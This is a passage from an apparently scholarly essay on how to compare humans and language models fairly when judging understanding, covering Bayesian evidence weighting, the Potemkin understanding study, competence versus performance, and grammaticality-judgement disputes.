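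Gilestro condenses the structural tests into one challenge, which he calls the concession test. He supposes that models keep improving as they have for five years, until they match or exceed human experts on unfamiliar tasks, and asks at what point the sceptic would concede that this is no longer mimicry. A good answer must describe a test that somebody could run and that would count in favour of a person or an animal that passed. The sceptic must also give the answer before the results come in. The examiner could meet these conditions by writing: "Either candidate gets credit for answering at least 18 of 20 new questions correctly, including five about places where gravity is weaker or the air is thicker than on Earth."

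This is a useful discipline, but someone in the trap may still be right, because the trap is a fault in how they hold their view. Gilestro accepts that careful sceptics still have grounds for doubt. They can argue, for example, that a model's words have no connection to perception and action, or that benchmarks reward fluency. He also defends attributing only functional intelligence, the capacity to achieve goals flexibly in a wide range of environments, and he allows that someone might accept this and still deny that the model understands.

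The third structural test also seems too strict. An engineer who opened up a fluent conversational program and found Block's lookup table inside would be right to deny, because of what the system is, that it was intelligent, however good its conversation had been. Gilestro can reply that the engineer isn't in the trap, because finding something other than a table would have changed the verdict, but this reply relies on the first test. Searle's argument raises a different difficulty because it concerns what understanding is. The right response to a proposed constitutive requirement is to examine the argument for it, and there may be no experiment for Searle to name. Anyone he persuades must still apply the requirement to students and explain why an exam is good evidence that they meet it.

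People who credit the model with understanding should also say in advance which failures would change their minds. Gilestro agrees, and suggests that this should now be the main question.

### Three meanings of "the same standard"

Giving humans and models the same test is the simplest way to apply one standard, but it doesn't guarantee that their marks are equally good evidence of understanding. If two students give perfect answers on a physics exam and the examiner learns that one saw the questions the day before, the examiner will trust that student's answers less, and this isn't prejudice. Similarly, a model may find a familiar exam easier to pass without understanding because its training text contained many worked answers. It may also find the exam harder for reasons unrelated to physics if the test conditions are unequal.

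Using the same standard can also mean requiring the same probability. The examiner might say that a candidate understands only when this is at least 95% probable. The right threshold depends on what the verdict is for. Licensing a pilot requires more confidence than praising homework, and a model that will do the pilot's job should have to meet the pilot's threshold. One candidate may need more evidence than the other to reach the same threshold. But a shared threshold gives little protection against a double standard by itself, because an examiner could require 95% for everyone and then treat every good answer from the model as worthless evidence.

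The last meaning of "the same standard" is the same rule of inference. For each candidate, the judge estimates how probable the answers would be if the candidate understood and if it didn't, then combines these estimates with what was known beforehand. The judge can reach different verdicts on identical answers only with evidence that one of those probabilities differs between the candidates. A fair examiner needs both the same rule and the same bar. Using the same test isn't required, but it makes the comparison easier.

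### The rule in numbers

The standard rule for combining evidence with prior knowledge is Bayes' rule. Let *U* be the hypothesis that the candidate understands free fall and *E* the evidence, such as a pass in the exam. In its odds form, the rule is:

P(*U* | *E*) / P(not-*U* | *E*) = [P(*U*) / P(not-*U*)] × [P(*E* | *U*) / P(*E* | not-*U*)]

The left side gives the odds that the candidate understands, after considering the evidence. The first bracket on the right gives the prior odds, before considering it. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the candidate understands than if it doesn't. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 3 become 3/4, or 75%.

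The numbers in this example are hypothetical. An examiner starts with even odds that the student understands, and the same for the model. Of the people and models that understand, 95% pass the first test. Only 5% of people who don't understand pass, but half of the models that don't understand do, perhaps because they have seen similar questions with answers. After the model passes, the examiner sets a second test, which 95% of models that understand would pass but only 5% of those that don't.

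| Result | Odds before | Likelihood ratio | Odds after | Probability of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student passes the first test | 1 | 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 | 19 | 95% |
| Model passes the first test | 1 | 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9 | 1.9 | about 66% |
| Model also passes the second test | 1.9 | 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 | 36.1 | about 97% |

After one test, the examiner with a 95% bar can credit the student with understanding but not the model. The verdicts differ even though the examiner applies the same rule and the same bar to both. A better test removes the difference.

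The second test has this effect only if it is independent of the first, meaning that models that passed the first without understanding are no more likely to pass the second than other models that don't understand. Suppose that both tests use textbook questions, and that models without understanding pass by recalling the textbook. Nearly all of those that passed the first test would then pass the second, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1 and the probability would stay near 66%, even after a hundred more questions of the same kind.

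If the model fails the first test, the likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.50, or 0.1, and the probability that it understands drops from 50% to about 9%. So this test is quite good at ruling out understanding, though poor at confirming it. This assumes that models which understand nearly always pass, which would be false if something unrelated to free fall often made them fail.

The hard part is estimating how often candidates pass a test without understanding. Teachers have long experience of students who did well in one exam and turned out to be confused in the next course, but nobody has an agreed list of models that don't understand free fall. A judge who defines understanding in terms of abilities can make progress by checking how often models that pass a short test fail a much wider one. A judge who assumes that no model understands will treat every pass by a model as a false pass, so no pass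 can count as evidence that a model understands.

Gilestro describes the mimicry trap in similar terms. If real understanding requires an essence that affects neither behaviour nor anything researchers could find inside a system, every observation is equally probable with or without it. The likelihood ratio is then always 1, so no observation can change the judge's opinion. The same is true when the judge is assessing a student, although people who reason this way about models rarely mention it.

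### Where the prior odds come from

Assuming even prior odds is convenient for an illustration, but real examiners know how previous students on the course did and how this student did in the last assignment. For a model, the equivalent is the record of earlier versions and similar models on comparable questions. In both cases the prior summarizes older evidence, and a judge should be able to say what that evidence is.

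Shared biology may be part of the standard. Hyslop's analogy from brains supports attributing understanding to the student but not to the model. The lack of this support doesn't prove that the model can't understand, just as an applicant without a reference may still be good at the job.

Biology is mainly evidence about whether a being can understand anything at all, which was the "thick" doubt about other minds. The student's exam marks are evidence on a "thin" question, whether this person has grasped this topic. People with normal brains fail physics every year, so the pass rate on the course is a better guide to the thin question than anatomy is.

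A judge also has to avoid counting the same fact twice. The model could pass without understanding because it has been exposed to physics textbooks, and the illustration already allows for this by setting that chance at one half. Lowering the prior odds for the same reason would penalise the model again. Gilestro puts evidence about a system's mechanism into the prior, while others might treat it as a further test result. Both methods give the same answer as long as the evidence is counted only once.

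In Gilestro's thought experiment about priors, a language model arrives in an alien probe with the same behaviour and internal workings as the real one, but with no record of how it was built. He expects that many readers would give it a higher prior than they give the real one. He doesn't conclude that construction history is irrelevant, and part of the difference would be reasonable, because a machine from another planet is less likely to have picked up its explanation of free fall from our textbooks. But a judge who would give the alien machine a much higher prior should check whether this reason accounts for the whole gap.

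Disagreement about priors matters less as good evidence accumulates. Suppose a sceptic starts by giving the model a 10% chance of understanding, or odds of 1 to 9. After both tests in the illustration, the sceptic's odds are 36.1/9, or about 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. One more independent test as good as the second raises this to about 99%. Only a judge who starts at exactly zero will never change their mind, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

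### Keystone sets

The illustration assumed that models can pass a test without understanding far more often than people can. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tries to show something similar. A complete test of whether someone understands haiku would cover every possible poem, but the paper argues that a handful of questions is enough for people, because they misunderstand concepts in only a few systematic ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every example wrong in the same way.

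They state this formally. Let *X* be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that assigns 1 to each string it treats as valid and 0 to the rest. Exactly one interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. Let *F*ₕ be the set of interpretations people might have. A keystone set *S* is a minimal subset of *X* such that, for any *f* in *F*ₕ, if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*. So no one who misunderstands the concept would get every keystone question right.

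Let *F*ₗ be the set of interpretations that language models might have. A model has "potemkin understanding" if its interpretation agrees with *f*\* on the whole keystone set but differs elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. The main theoretical result is that keystone tests made for people are valid for models if *F*ₗ = *F*ₕ, that is, if people and models can misunderstand the concept in the same ways.

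That condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. A model could have bizarre misunderstandings that no person has had, and the test would still work as long as each misunderstanding produced a wrong answer to some question in *S*. Evidence that models make unusual mistakes therefore invalidates an exam only if it shows that they make them after getting the keystone questions right.

In Bayesian terms, a perfect keystone set is a test that nobody passes without understanding, which makes the likelihood ratio for people infinite. No actual exam is that good, and the illustration's 5% pass rate among people without understanding is more realistic. How much higher that rate is for models is an empirical question.

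### What the Potemkin study found

Mancoridis and colleagues used correct definitions as their initial test of understanding, reasoning that we trust people who can clearly define a haiku to understand what one is. They chose 32 concepts, made up of 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, had to define each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The researchers then measured how often the models made mistakes in using concepts they had defined correctly.

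| Task | What the model had to do | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Generate | Produce an example that meets set constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Change something so that it becomes an example or stops being one | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is on a different scale. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 mean "no better than guessing". A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples, not most of them.

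In one case GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it was asked to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When the researchers asked separately whether the two words rhyme, it seemed to recognise that they don't. They say no person would give this combination of answers.

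Psychologists and economics students helped to write or label the examples, but the researchers did not ask any people to define the 32 concepts and then do the same tasks. Their only reply to the worry that the tasks might also be too hard for people is that "qualitatively" this isn't so, and they print a selection of mistakes that someone who understood the concepts would not make. These examples show that some of the failures are strange, but they can't show how often people would fail.

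The results by subject suggest that people would sometimes fail these tasks. Claude 3.5 made no errors in generating examples of psychological biases, while Gemini 2.0 failed every time in game theory. The game theory task required tables of payoffs that satisfied numerical constraints, such as having no repeated numbers or producing an equilibrium with given probabilities. A student who understands the concept could still make mistakes on this task. Each model produced only one example per concept, so Gemini's failure rate in game theory is based on at most nine answers. In classifying biases, the models had to match the majority opinion of three psychologists about posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, so some of the answers counted as errors may be cases on which reasonable judges differ.

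A separate test needed no answer key. Nine models produced examples and non-examples of each concept, and each model then classified its own output in a fresh query. On the same doubled scale, where 1 is as bad as guessing, GPT-4o's inconsistency was 0.64, which means its classifications contradicted its earlier output about a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1's inconsistency was 0.04. But a model can be consistent and still wrong, since DeepSeek-R1 did about as badly as the others on the original tasks, and worse than most at editing.

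### Students memorise definitions too

The obvious objection is that stating a definition doesn't show that a person understands the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues partly concede this, saying we might not trust that a student who can state the quadratic formula understands it until we have seen them use it a few times.

Education researchers have studied for decades how people can state a definition without applying it. Vinner and Dreyfus (1989), in *Images and Definitions for the Concept of Function*, asked college students and school teachers whether particular graphs and rules were functions, then asked them at the end to define a function. Some of those who gave the modern definition had not followed it in the earlier questions, relying instead on narrower ideas, such as that a function must have a single formula. People can also fail to apply very simple rules that they state correctly.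 Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, cite earlier experiments in which people who could correctly say how to tell odd numbers from even ones often took 798 to be odd. Many of those who got it right still thought that 798 was "less even" than 400.

On the formal definition, someone who states the rule for even numbers and then calls 798 odd has an interpretation that differs from *f*\*. Either this person has potemkin understanding of even numbers, or stating the rule was never a keystone. The second is much more plausible, so the study's main result shows that a correct definition is weak evidence that a model can use the concept, not that models misunderstand in inhuman ways. A correct definition may be weak evidence about a person too.

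The objection doesn't excuse the models' failures, though. On an ability-based account, a model or student that misapplies a concept in 40% of attempts has at best a partial understanding of it. The objection also doesn't show that definitions are equally weak evidence for models and students. Nearly every model defined nearly every concept correctly, so a correct definition did very little to distinguish the models that could use a concept from those that couldn't. Students vary more in whether they can define a concept at all, and those who can probably use it better than those who can't.

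Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a more demanding keystone, which combined the definition with some classification questions. They counted a model as understanding a concept if it then got ten further questions right. This happened 19% of the time with the definition alone and 40% of the time with four correct classifications added. The odds rose from about 0.23 to 0.67, so the four correct answers together have a likelihood ratio of a little under 3. This is one of the few real estimates of the quantity used in the Bayesian rule, and it is low. But the criterion is harsh, since a student who gets each question right with 95% probability would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

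To test directly whether people and models make the same kinds of mistakes, researchers have to give both the same questions. Studdiford and Lupyan gave 142 people and 46 models the same questions about everyday reasoning. In one scenario, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the participant has to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People often got this wrong. They averaged 71% over the whole set, where guessing would give 50%. In a second group of 70 people, those who had made a mistake tended to repeat it when the question came up again, so inattention doesn't explain the errors. The kinds of question that people found hard were also hard for the models. The model that resembled people most closely, a version of Google's Gemma 4, had results that correlated with theirs at 0.89 across question categories.

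The strongest models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87%, well above the human average, but their answers matched the human pattern less closely. This is a problem for the keystone argument, since an exam designed around human mistakes may be least suitable for the best models. The problem is smaller, though, because those models made fewer mistakes of any kind.

### Newer models

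The seven models in the Potemkin study date from 2024 and early 2025, and later research has tested newer ones only on related measures. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on 491 concepts. It measured whether a model's judgement of its own work agrees with what it was trying to produce. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 at confirming that its own examples of a concept were valid. It scored 0.13, not clearly better than chance, at rewriting a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct and then answering the new version. The fault could lie in either step, because a model that accidentally left a correct option in the question would be right to choose it.

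Self-consistency is not the same as understanding either. Someone who wrongly believes that a haiku's three lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will write haikus that way and judge them all correct. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that, on medical questions, the more self-consistent models were also more likely to repeat answers that physicians had confirmed were mistakes.

Two other studies come closer to the original comparison between stating and using, but they include few of the strongest models. *CORE* (2025) reports that when a model failed a mathematics exercise, it could usually recite the relevant definition correctly. GPT-4o, for example, could restate a theorem it had just failed to apply. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares recognising a character's mental state with using that knowledge to predict or judge behaviour. On one benchmark, a Llama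 model got 99.4% of the recognition questions right and 27.5% of the applied ones. On a second, the gaps were below nine percentage points, and on a third, a Qwen model did better at one of the applied tasks than at recognition. The gap evidently exists for some models and tasks, but its size on one benchmark is a poor guide to its size on another.

None of this repeats the 2025 test on the leading models of late 2026 or gives its questions to people. A fair repeat would first ask people and current models to define the concepts, then compare how those who defined them correctly did on the same classification, generation and editing tasks. Until somebody runs it, examiners have no measurement of how much better a correct definition indicates understanding in a student than in a model. On the free fall exam, it is safer to give either candidate few marks for defining free fall as motion under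 gravity alone, and most of the marks for working out what happens when the station stops.

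## Setting up a fair comparison

Suppose the examiner gives the student a practice paper, an hour and some scrap paper, but gives the model only the questions and tells it to answer each in one word. If the student does better, the examiner learns little about who understands free fall. Unequal conditions can also favour the model, for example if its instructions contain a hint that the student never sees. Careful marking can't correct for these differences in how the two were tested.

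### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, how far that capacity shows on a particular occasion. A student may perform well by cheating, or know the subject but perform badly because they panic. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) give both examples in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* and extend the distinction to machines. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

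They argue that researchers apply the distinction to people in both directions but to models in only one. When a model succeeds, researchers look for a shortcut that would explain the success without competence. When it fails, they tend to conclude that it lacks the capacity, without asking what else might have caused the failure. The psychologist Chaz Firestone had already argued in 2020 that a fair comparison requires carefully controlling the conditions for both people and machines.

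The linguist Roni Katzir does not accept that models have a competence separate from their performance. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) quotes his view that when models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". He argues that people can recover from a slip if they have more time, but that extra time does not help a model. Katzir is right that a model computes the same probabilities whenever it receives the same text. But a model that writes out its working adds new text to continue from, and Millière and Rathkopf cite a 2025 study in which allowing more of this working raised scores on hard mathematics and science questions. Developers now train models to work this way, which makes Katzir's view harder to defend than it was in 2023.

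An auxiliary demand is something a test requires besides the capacity it is meant to measure, and it makes failure less informative. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, failing the first test cut the probability that the model understood from 50% to about 9%. Suppose the exam software also rejects any answer in the wrong format, and half of all models fail for this reason, whether or not they understand. The pass rate drops from 95% to 47.5% among models that understand, and from 50% to 25% among those that don't. The likelihood ratio for a failure is now 0.525/0.75, or 0.7, so failing lowers the probability of understanding only to about 41%.

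For Millière and Rathkopf, an auxiliary demand must lower performance and be conceptually independent of the capacity being tested. Whether it is independent depends on the target the examiner wrote down. Arithmetic is an auxiliary demand if the target is knowing what would happen to the astronauts, but not if the target is calculating how far they fall. A model's defenders may blame an auxiliary demand for every failure, and if they do, they should be willing to remove the demand and see whether the score improves.

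### The nested-grammar case

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", one subject and verb ("man" and "holds") sit inside another pair ("keys" and "are"). Many linguists consider the ability to handle such nesting central to human language. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested this ability in four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They gave each model the start of a sentence and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the correct verb form than to the wrong one.

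Without the words "near the cabinet", the largest GPT-2 made almost no mistakes. With them, all four models scored below the 50% expected by chance on the inner verb in one condition, where the nouns were plural, singular and plural, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red". The models usually ranked "hold" above "holds", so something was biasing them towards the wrong form, perhaps the plural nouns on either side of "man".

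The "Unlike Humans" in the title refers to an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which people also found sentences of this kind difficult but scored above chance. That experiment was in Italian and the GPT-2 test was in English, so people and GPT-2 were tested on different sentences.

The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen noticed a more serious mismatch in 2023. The people had received instructions, training with examples, and feedback on their answers, while the models had received only the test sentences. Lampinen gave a larger model, Chinchilla, several example sentences before each test sentence, as a rough equivalent of the training. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, reports that Chinchilla then did better than people even in the hardest conditions. With examples, models also handled deeper nesting than anyone had tested in people. Lampinen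 also reanalyzed the human data and found that even after training, people were close to chance the first few times they saw the difficult structures.

The rerun changed the model as well as the prompt, so Chinchilla's size might explain some of the improvement. Size probably doesn't explain all of it, because GPT-3, which is also much larger than GPT-2, scored no better than chance in the same condition on a public benchmark.

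The examples may have taught Chinchilla the pattern rather than revealed a competence it already had, but the people's training may have done the same for them. The original comparison tested people after practice and models without it, so it held models to a harder standard. Both people and Chinchilla can handle these sentences after a little practice, and the evidence that either can do so without practice is weak.

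### Letters, counting and time to think

Identical instructions don't guarantee a fair test, because a step that is trivial for a person can be hard for a model. A person who reads "strawberry" sees ten letters. A language model receives one or a few tokens, which don't spell the word out. To count the r's, the model has to have learned the spelling of its tokens from other text. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) note that models built on such tokens are also sensitive to spelling errors, and they point to models that read raw bytes as a promising alternative. A wrong answer about the number of r's is good evidence that a model can't reliably count letters, but poor evidence that it doesn't know what a strawberry is.

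The need to count can also interfere with tests of other abilities. In one type of analogy puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, and the solver must change MNO in the same way. The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is MNQ. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles like this. Lewis and Mitchell then gave models an alphabet in a scrambled order, found that their scores fell, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models do badly unless they can run code.

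Millière and Rathkopf, who describe the exchange, think this could explain the gap. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the printed alphabet as often as they like. Researchers can check the explanation by testing counting separately, or by letting the models run code and seeing whether the analogies improve. If a model can count along the scrambled alphabet and still gets the analogy wrong, trouble with counting doesn't explain the error.

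A candidate's score can also depend on how much time or computation it is allowed. One experimental model lets researchers choose how many rounds of internal computation it does before answering. It had to complete a sentence saying what was too big when someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars needed larger jars. It favoured "jars" after a few rounds and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. No computation limit is exactly equivalent to giving the student an hour. It is reasonable to raise each candidate's limit until its score stops improving and then compare those scores, unless the claim is about speed.

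### A model's answers and its sentence probabilities

There are two ways to find out whether a model can tell "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied". Researchers can ask it which sentence is better English, or they can skip the question and compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. For a sentence made up of tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

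log P(*w*₁…*w*ₙ) = Σ log P(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁…*w*ᵢ₋₁)

Hu and Levy compared the two methods in six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. To test grammar, they used 735 pairs of sentences that differed in one critical feature. Comparing probabilities nearly always gave better results than asking. When asked, every model that scored above chance did better if it saw both sentences together than if it judged each one separately. The less a question resembled predicting the next word, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities.

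They conclude that a wrong answer to a question about language doesn't show that the model has failed to learn the rule. They suggest that if models have a competence distinct from their performance, sentence probabilities are the natural place to look for it, while answers to prompts are performance. This distinction helps researchers find out why a model failed. It is harder to apply to the systems most people use, because companies often don't release the probabilities. OpenAI removed access to them for one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before the paper was accepted. Worked examples might have narrowed the gap between the two measures, but the models in the study received none.

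Sentence probabilities also make it difficult to compare models with people, because an examiner who uses them to credit a model is relying on a kind of evidence that no student can supply.

### The dispute over grammaticality judgements

This difficulty is at the centre of a dispute between two groups of linguists and cognitive scientists. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, gave two GPT-3 models and ChatGPT 80 sentences, half of them grammatical, and asked each model ten times whether each sentence was grammatically correct. The three models were right 59%, 56% and 57% of the time. They answered yes about 75% of the time, and none of them beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Their answers also often changed when a question was repeated. Eighty people who judged the same sentences were more accurate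 and more consistent.

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion from the same sentences. They compared the probabilities that the two GPT-3 models assigned to matched grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and found that the models nearly always gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They also asked two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the original kind of question, and these models did better than the people had.

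In their reply, *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (2024), Leivada, Dentella and Günther accuse Hu and colleagues of a double standard that favours the models. People had to judge whether each sentence was grammatical on its own, while the models only had to assign more probability to the better sentence in a pair. So Leivada and colleagues looked for a single probability cut-off that would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The best possible cut-off classified 60% of the sentences correctly for one GPT-3 model and 58% for the other. For 13 other models, the figures ranged from 55% to 61%.

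Leivada and colleagues also object to the scoring. The models were supposed to answer C for correct or N for not correct. Hu and colleagues counted the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct C, and excluded another reply that contained neither letter. Leivada and colleagues count both replies as errors. Under that rule, people again beat the two GPT-3 models, though the newer models still did better than the GPT-3 models. They suspect that the test sentences were online and ended up in the newer models' training data.

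The complaint about scoring is fair, since no examiner would accept the answer about Karen from a student. The cut-off is a less convincing test, because a sentence's probability depends on its length and on how common its words are, as well as on its grammar. One of the grammatical test sentences, about an ancient manuscript, a grad student and a card catalogue, is 26 words long. The ungrammatical "I eated an apple" would almost certainly be more probable. Averaging over the number of words corrects for length, though Leivada and colleagues report that it gave slightly lower accuracy, and rare words and unusual topics still affect the average. Comparing matched pairs of sentences removes most of these influences. Leivada and colleagues reply that people don't need pairs. This is a good reason to deny that the models judge sentences as people do, but the models may still have learned the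 grammatical difference.

The original study also treated people and models differently. Each person saw ten sentences of a single type, such as sentences with several adjectives in a row. Each sentence appeared ten times, in random order, so people had plenty of opportunity to compare the good ones with the bad. The models received all eight types mixed together. The researchers also removed 14 people who had failed attention checks, but had no equivalent check for the models.

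Dentella and colleagues mention that people without formal education in a language can find it harder to reflect on it, so researchers often ask participants to judge sentences by how they themselves speak. Researchers don't conclude that people who struggle with these judgments have no grammar, and they should make the same allowance for models. The probabilities are good evidence that the GPT-3 models had learned many grammatical distinctions, though the answers are good evidence that they couldn't report them reliably.

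A fairer test would give people pairs as well. The BLiMP benchmark, which has 67,000 pairs of English sentences, comes close. Millière reports that GPT-2 assigned more probability to the right sentence in 81.5% of pairs, while individual people choosing between the two scored an estimated 88.6%. The measurements still differ, but the gap is much smaller than in the judgement test, even though GPT-2 is older than any of the models in that test.

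### Two games against a hidden algorithm

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) has a more recent design that is worth studying, partly because the researchers describe its mismatches openly. They tested 251 people and 2,099 runs of four models in two games to see whether models can work out what an opponent is thinking and use that to choose their moves.

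In the inspection game, the player was an employee who chose each round whether to work or shirk, while the employer, an algorithm, chose whether to inspect. The algorithm tracked the player's habits and accounted for what the player might expect it to do. The other game was rock-paper-scissors against algorithms of three levels of sophistication.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff rules and opponents | Same | Same |
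| Inspection game | 150 rounds | 150 rounds |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 40 rounds against each of three opponents | 40 rounds against one opponent per run |
| Time to choose | 4 seconds in the inspection game, 3 in the other | No limit |
| Names of the moves in rock-paper-scissors | Rock, paper, scissors | J, Q, Z |
| Record of earlier rounds | None | The last ten |
| Instruction to predict the opponent's move | None | In some runs, though never for GPT-5 |

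Testing models differently from people can make a comparison fairer. Here, the models were given letters in place of "rock", "paper" and "scissors" to stop them favouring some of the usual names whatever the opponent did, as models tend to do. But this also meant that the models had to apply an unfamiliar set of rules, whereas people have known since childhood that rock beats scissors.

In the inspection game, people earned an average of 0.55 per round on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 earned 0.37 when the researchers only asked for its choice. It shirked 95% of the time, which made it easy to catch. When the prompt told it to predict the employer's move first, it earned 0.56, about the same as people. GPT-5, which reasons before answering without such an instruction, earned 0.53, also not significantly different from people. DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved when told to predict,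 but still earned less than people.

The instruction may have removed an auxiliary demand, or it may have given away part of the answer, since predicting the opponent is the ability under test. The models' predictions help to decide between these explanations. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's move better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Gemini did worse, yet both earned more than before, so their gains can't have come from predicting the opponent well. Both probably gained because they stopped making almost the same choice every time.

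In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three opponents, and only GPT-5 did better as the opponents became more sophisticated. People did slightly worse, and DeepSeek did much worse, although telling it to predict reduced the decline. This is good evidence that GPT-5 can adapt to an opponent. It is weaker evidence that GPT-5 adapts better than people do, because it had unlimited time and a written record of the last ten rounds. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same record, or giving the models human limits, would have strengthened their claims.

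A hundred runs of GPT-5 are repeated tests of one system, whereas a hundred people differ in age, experience and ability. The researchers found that runs of the same model barely varied, so they could interpret some of their analyses only for people. The 2,099 runs give a precise estimate of how four models behave with these prompts, but they are a sample of only four models.

### What the judge brings to the comparison

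Even a well-matched test can produce an unfair verdict if the judge is biased. The familiar bias is anthropomorphism, attributing human traits to something without good reason, as ELIZA's users did. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for the opposite mistake, refusing to recognise humanlike traits in other animals when there is good evidence for them. Millière and Rathkopf warn against correcting one bias by adopting the other. A judge makes this mistake by marking a model down to avoid sounding naive.

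The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of defining a mental ability in human terms and then exaggerating how well humans do it. A judge who makes this mistake compares the model with an imagined person who applies every rule consistently and never misreads a question. Real people do worse. For example, some people who could state the rule for even numbers thought 798 was odd. Testing actual people helps avoid this mistake.

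Researchers' own language may encourage anthropomorphism. Ibrahim and Cheng used a small language model to find sentences in which "he" or "she" was a more probable substitute for a system's name than "it". Among computer science papers that mention large language models, the share of abstracts with at least one such sentence rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. This measure can't show whether the wording is justified, because people would also write this way about a model that really does reason.

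*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct, experimental evidence that presentation affects judgement. In the study, 470 American adults were randomly assigned to watch either no video or a short one presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. They then rated how far models have each of 40 capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 2.76 among those who saw the companion video and 2.40 among everyone else. For cognitive capacities such as reasoning and remembering, the averages were 5.00 and 4.47. The companion video made no difference to ratings of bodily capacities such as feeling tired.

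The effect is small, but the models did not differ between the groups. The effect appeared again nine months later in a new sample of 604 people. Some of these people first answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious model whose answers often contradicted themselves. Among those who saw the companion video, people who had done this task gave lower cognitive ratings (5.41) than people who had not (5.83). So people's attributions responded to evidence as well as to the framing. The participants had no special knowledge of AI. An experienced examiner might be harder to influence, but it would be unwise to rely on that when the source of an answer is so easy to hide.

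### A checklist for the exam

For the free fall exam, the examiner could guard against most of these problems as follows:

- Fix the questions, the pass mark and the treatment of odd replies before seeing any answers. For instance, an answer with the right prediction in the wrong format might earn full marks, whoever wrote it.
- Give everyone the same instructions and worked examples. If the model needs a different format, try that format on some of the students too.
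- Test suspected auxiliary demands separately. A few sums with no physics in them will show whether a candidate's trouble is with arithmetic.
- Recruit real students, including some who have never studied physics, so that there is an estimate of how often people pass without understanding. Report the range of their scores as well as the average, and apply the same rules for excluding bad data to people and models.
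- Run the model several times, and treat the results as repeated tests of one candidate.
- Hide the source of each answer from the markers, after putting all the answers into the same layout and setting the same word limit. Then ask the markers to guess which answers came from the model. If they guess much better than chance, the scoring wasn't really blind.
- List the differences that remain, and say which candidate each one probably helps.

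## Judging successes and errors on new problems

Once the conditions are fair, the examiner can add a question that neither candidate is likely to have seen. For example, would astronauts still float if their space station sat on top of a tower 400 kilometres high instead of orbiting? They wouldn't, because the tower would hold the station up. They would stand on its floor and weigh nearly nine-tenths of what they weigh on the ground. A candidate who says that they float because they and the station are falling together has given the standard answer for an orbiting station. This error might seem to show that the candidate never understood free fall, and many researchers have reasoned this way about language models.

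### The argument from fragile performance

Grzankowski and colleagues call this reasoning the "robustness strategy" and set it out roughly as follows:

1. If a model has a certain capacity, it should do well on every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails at a task of one of these types.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the capacity, because the capacity no longer best explains its successes.

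The conclusion is modest. It tells us to lower our confidence, and the likelihood ratio determines by how much.

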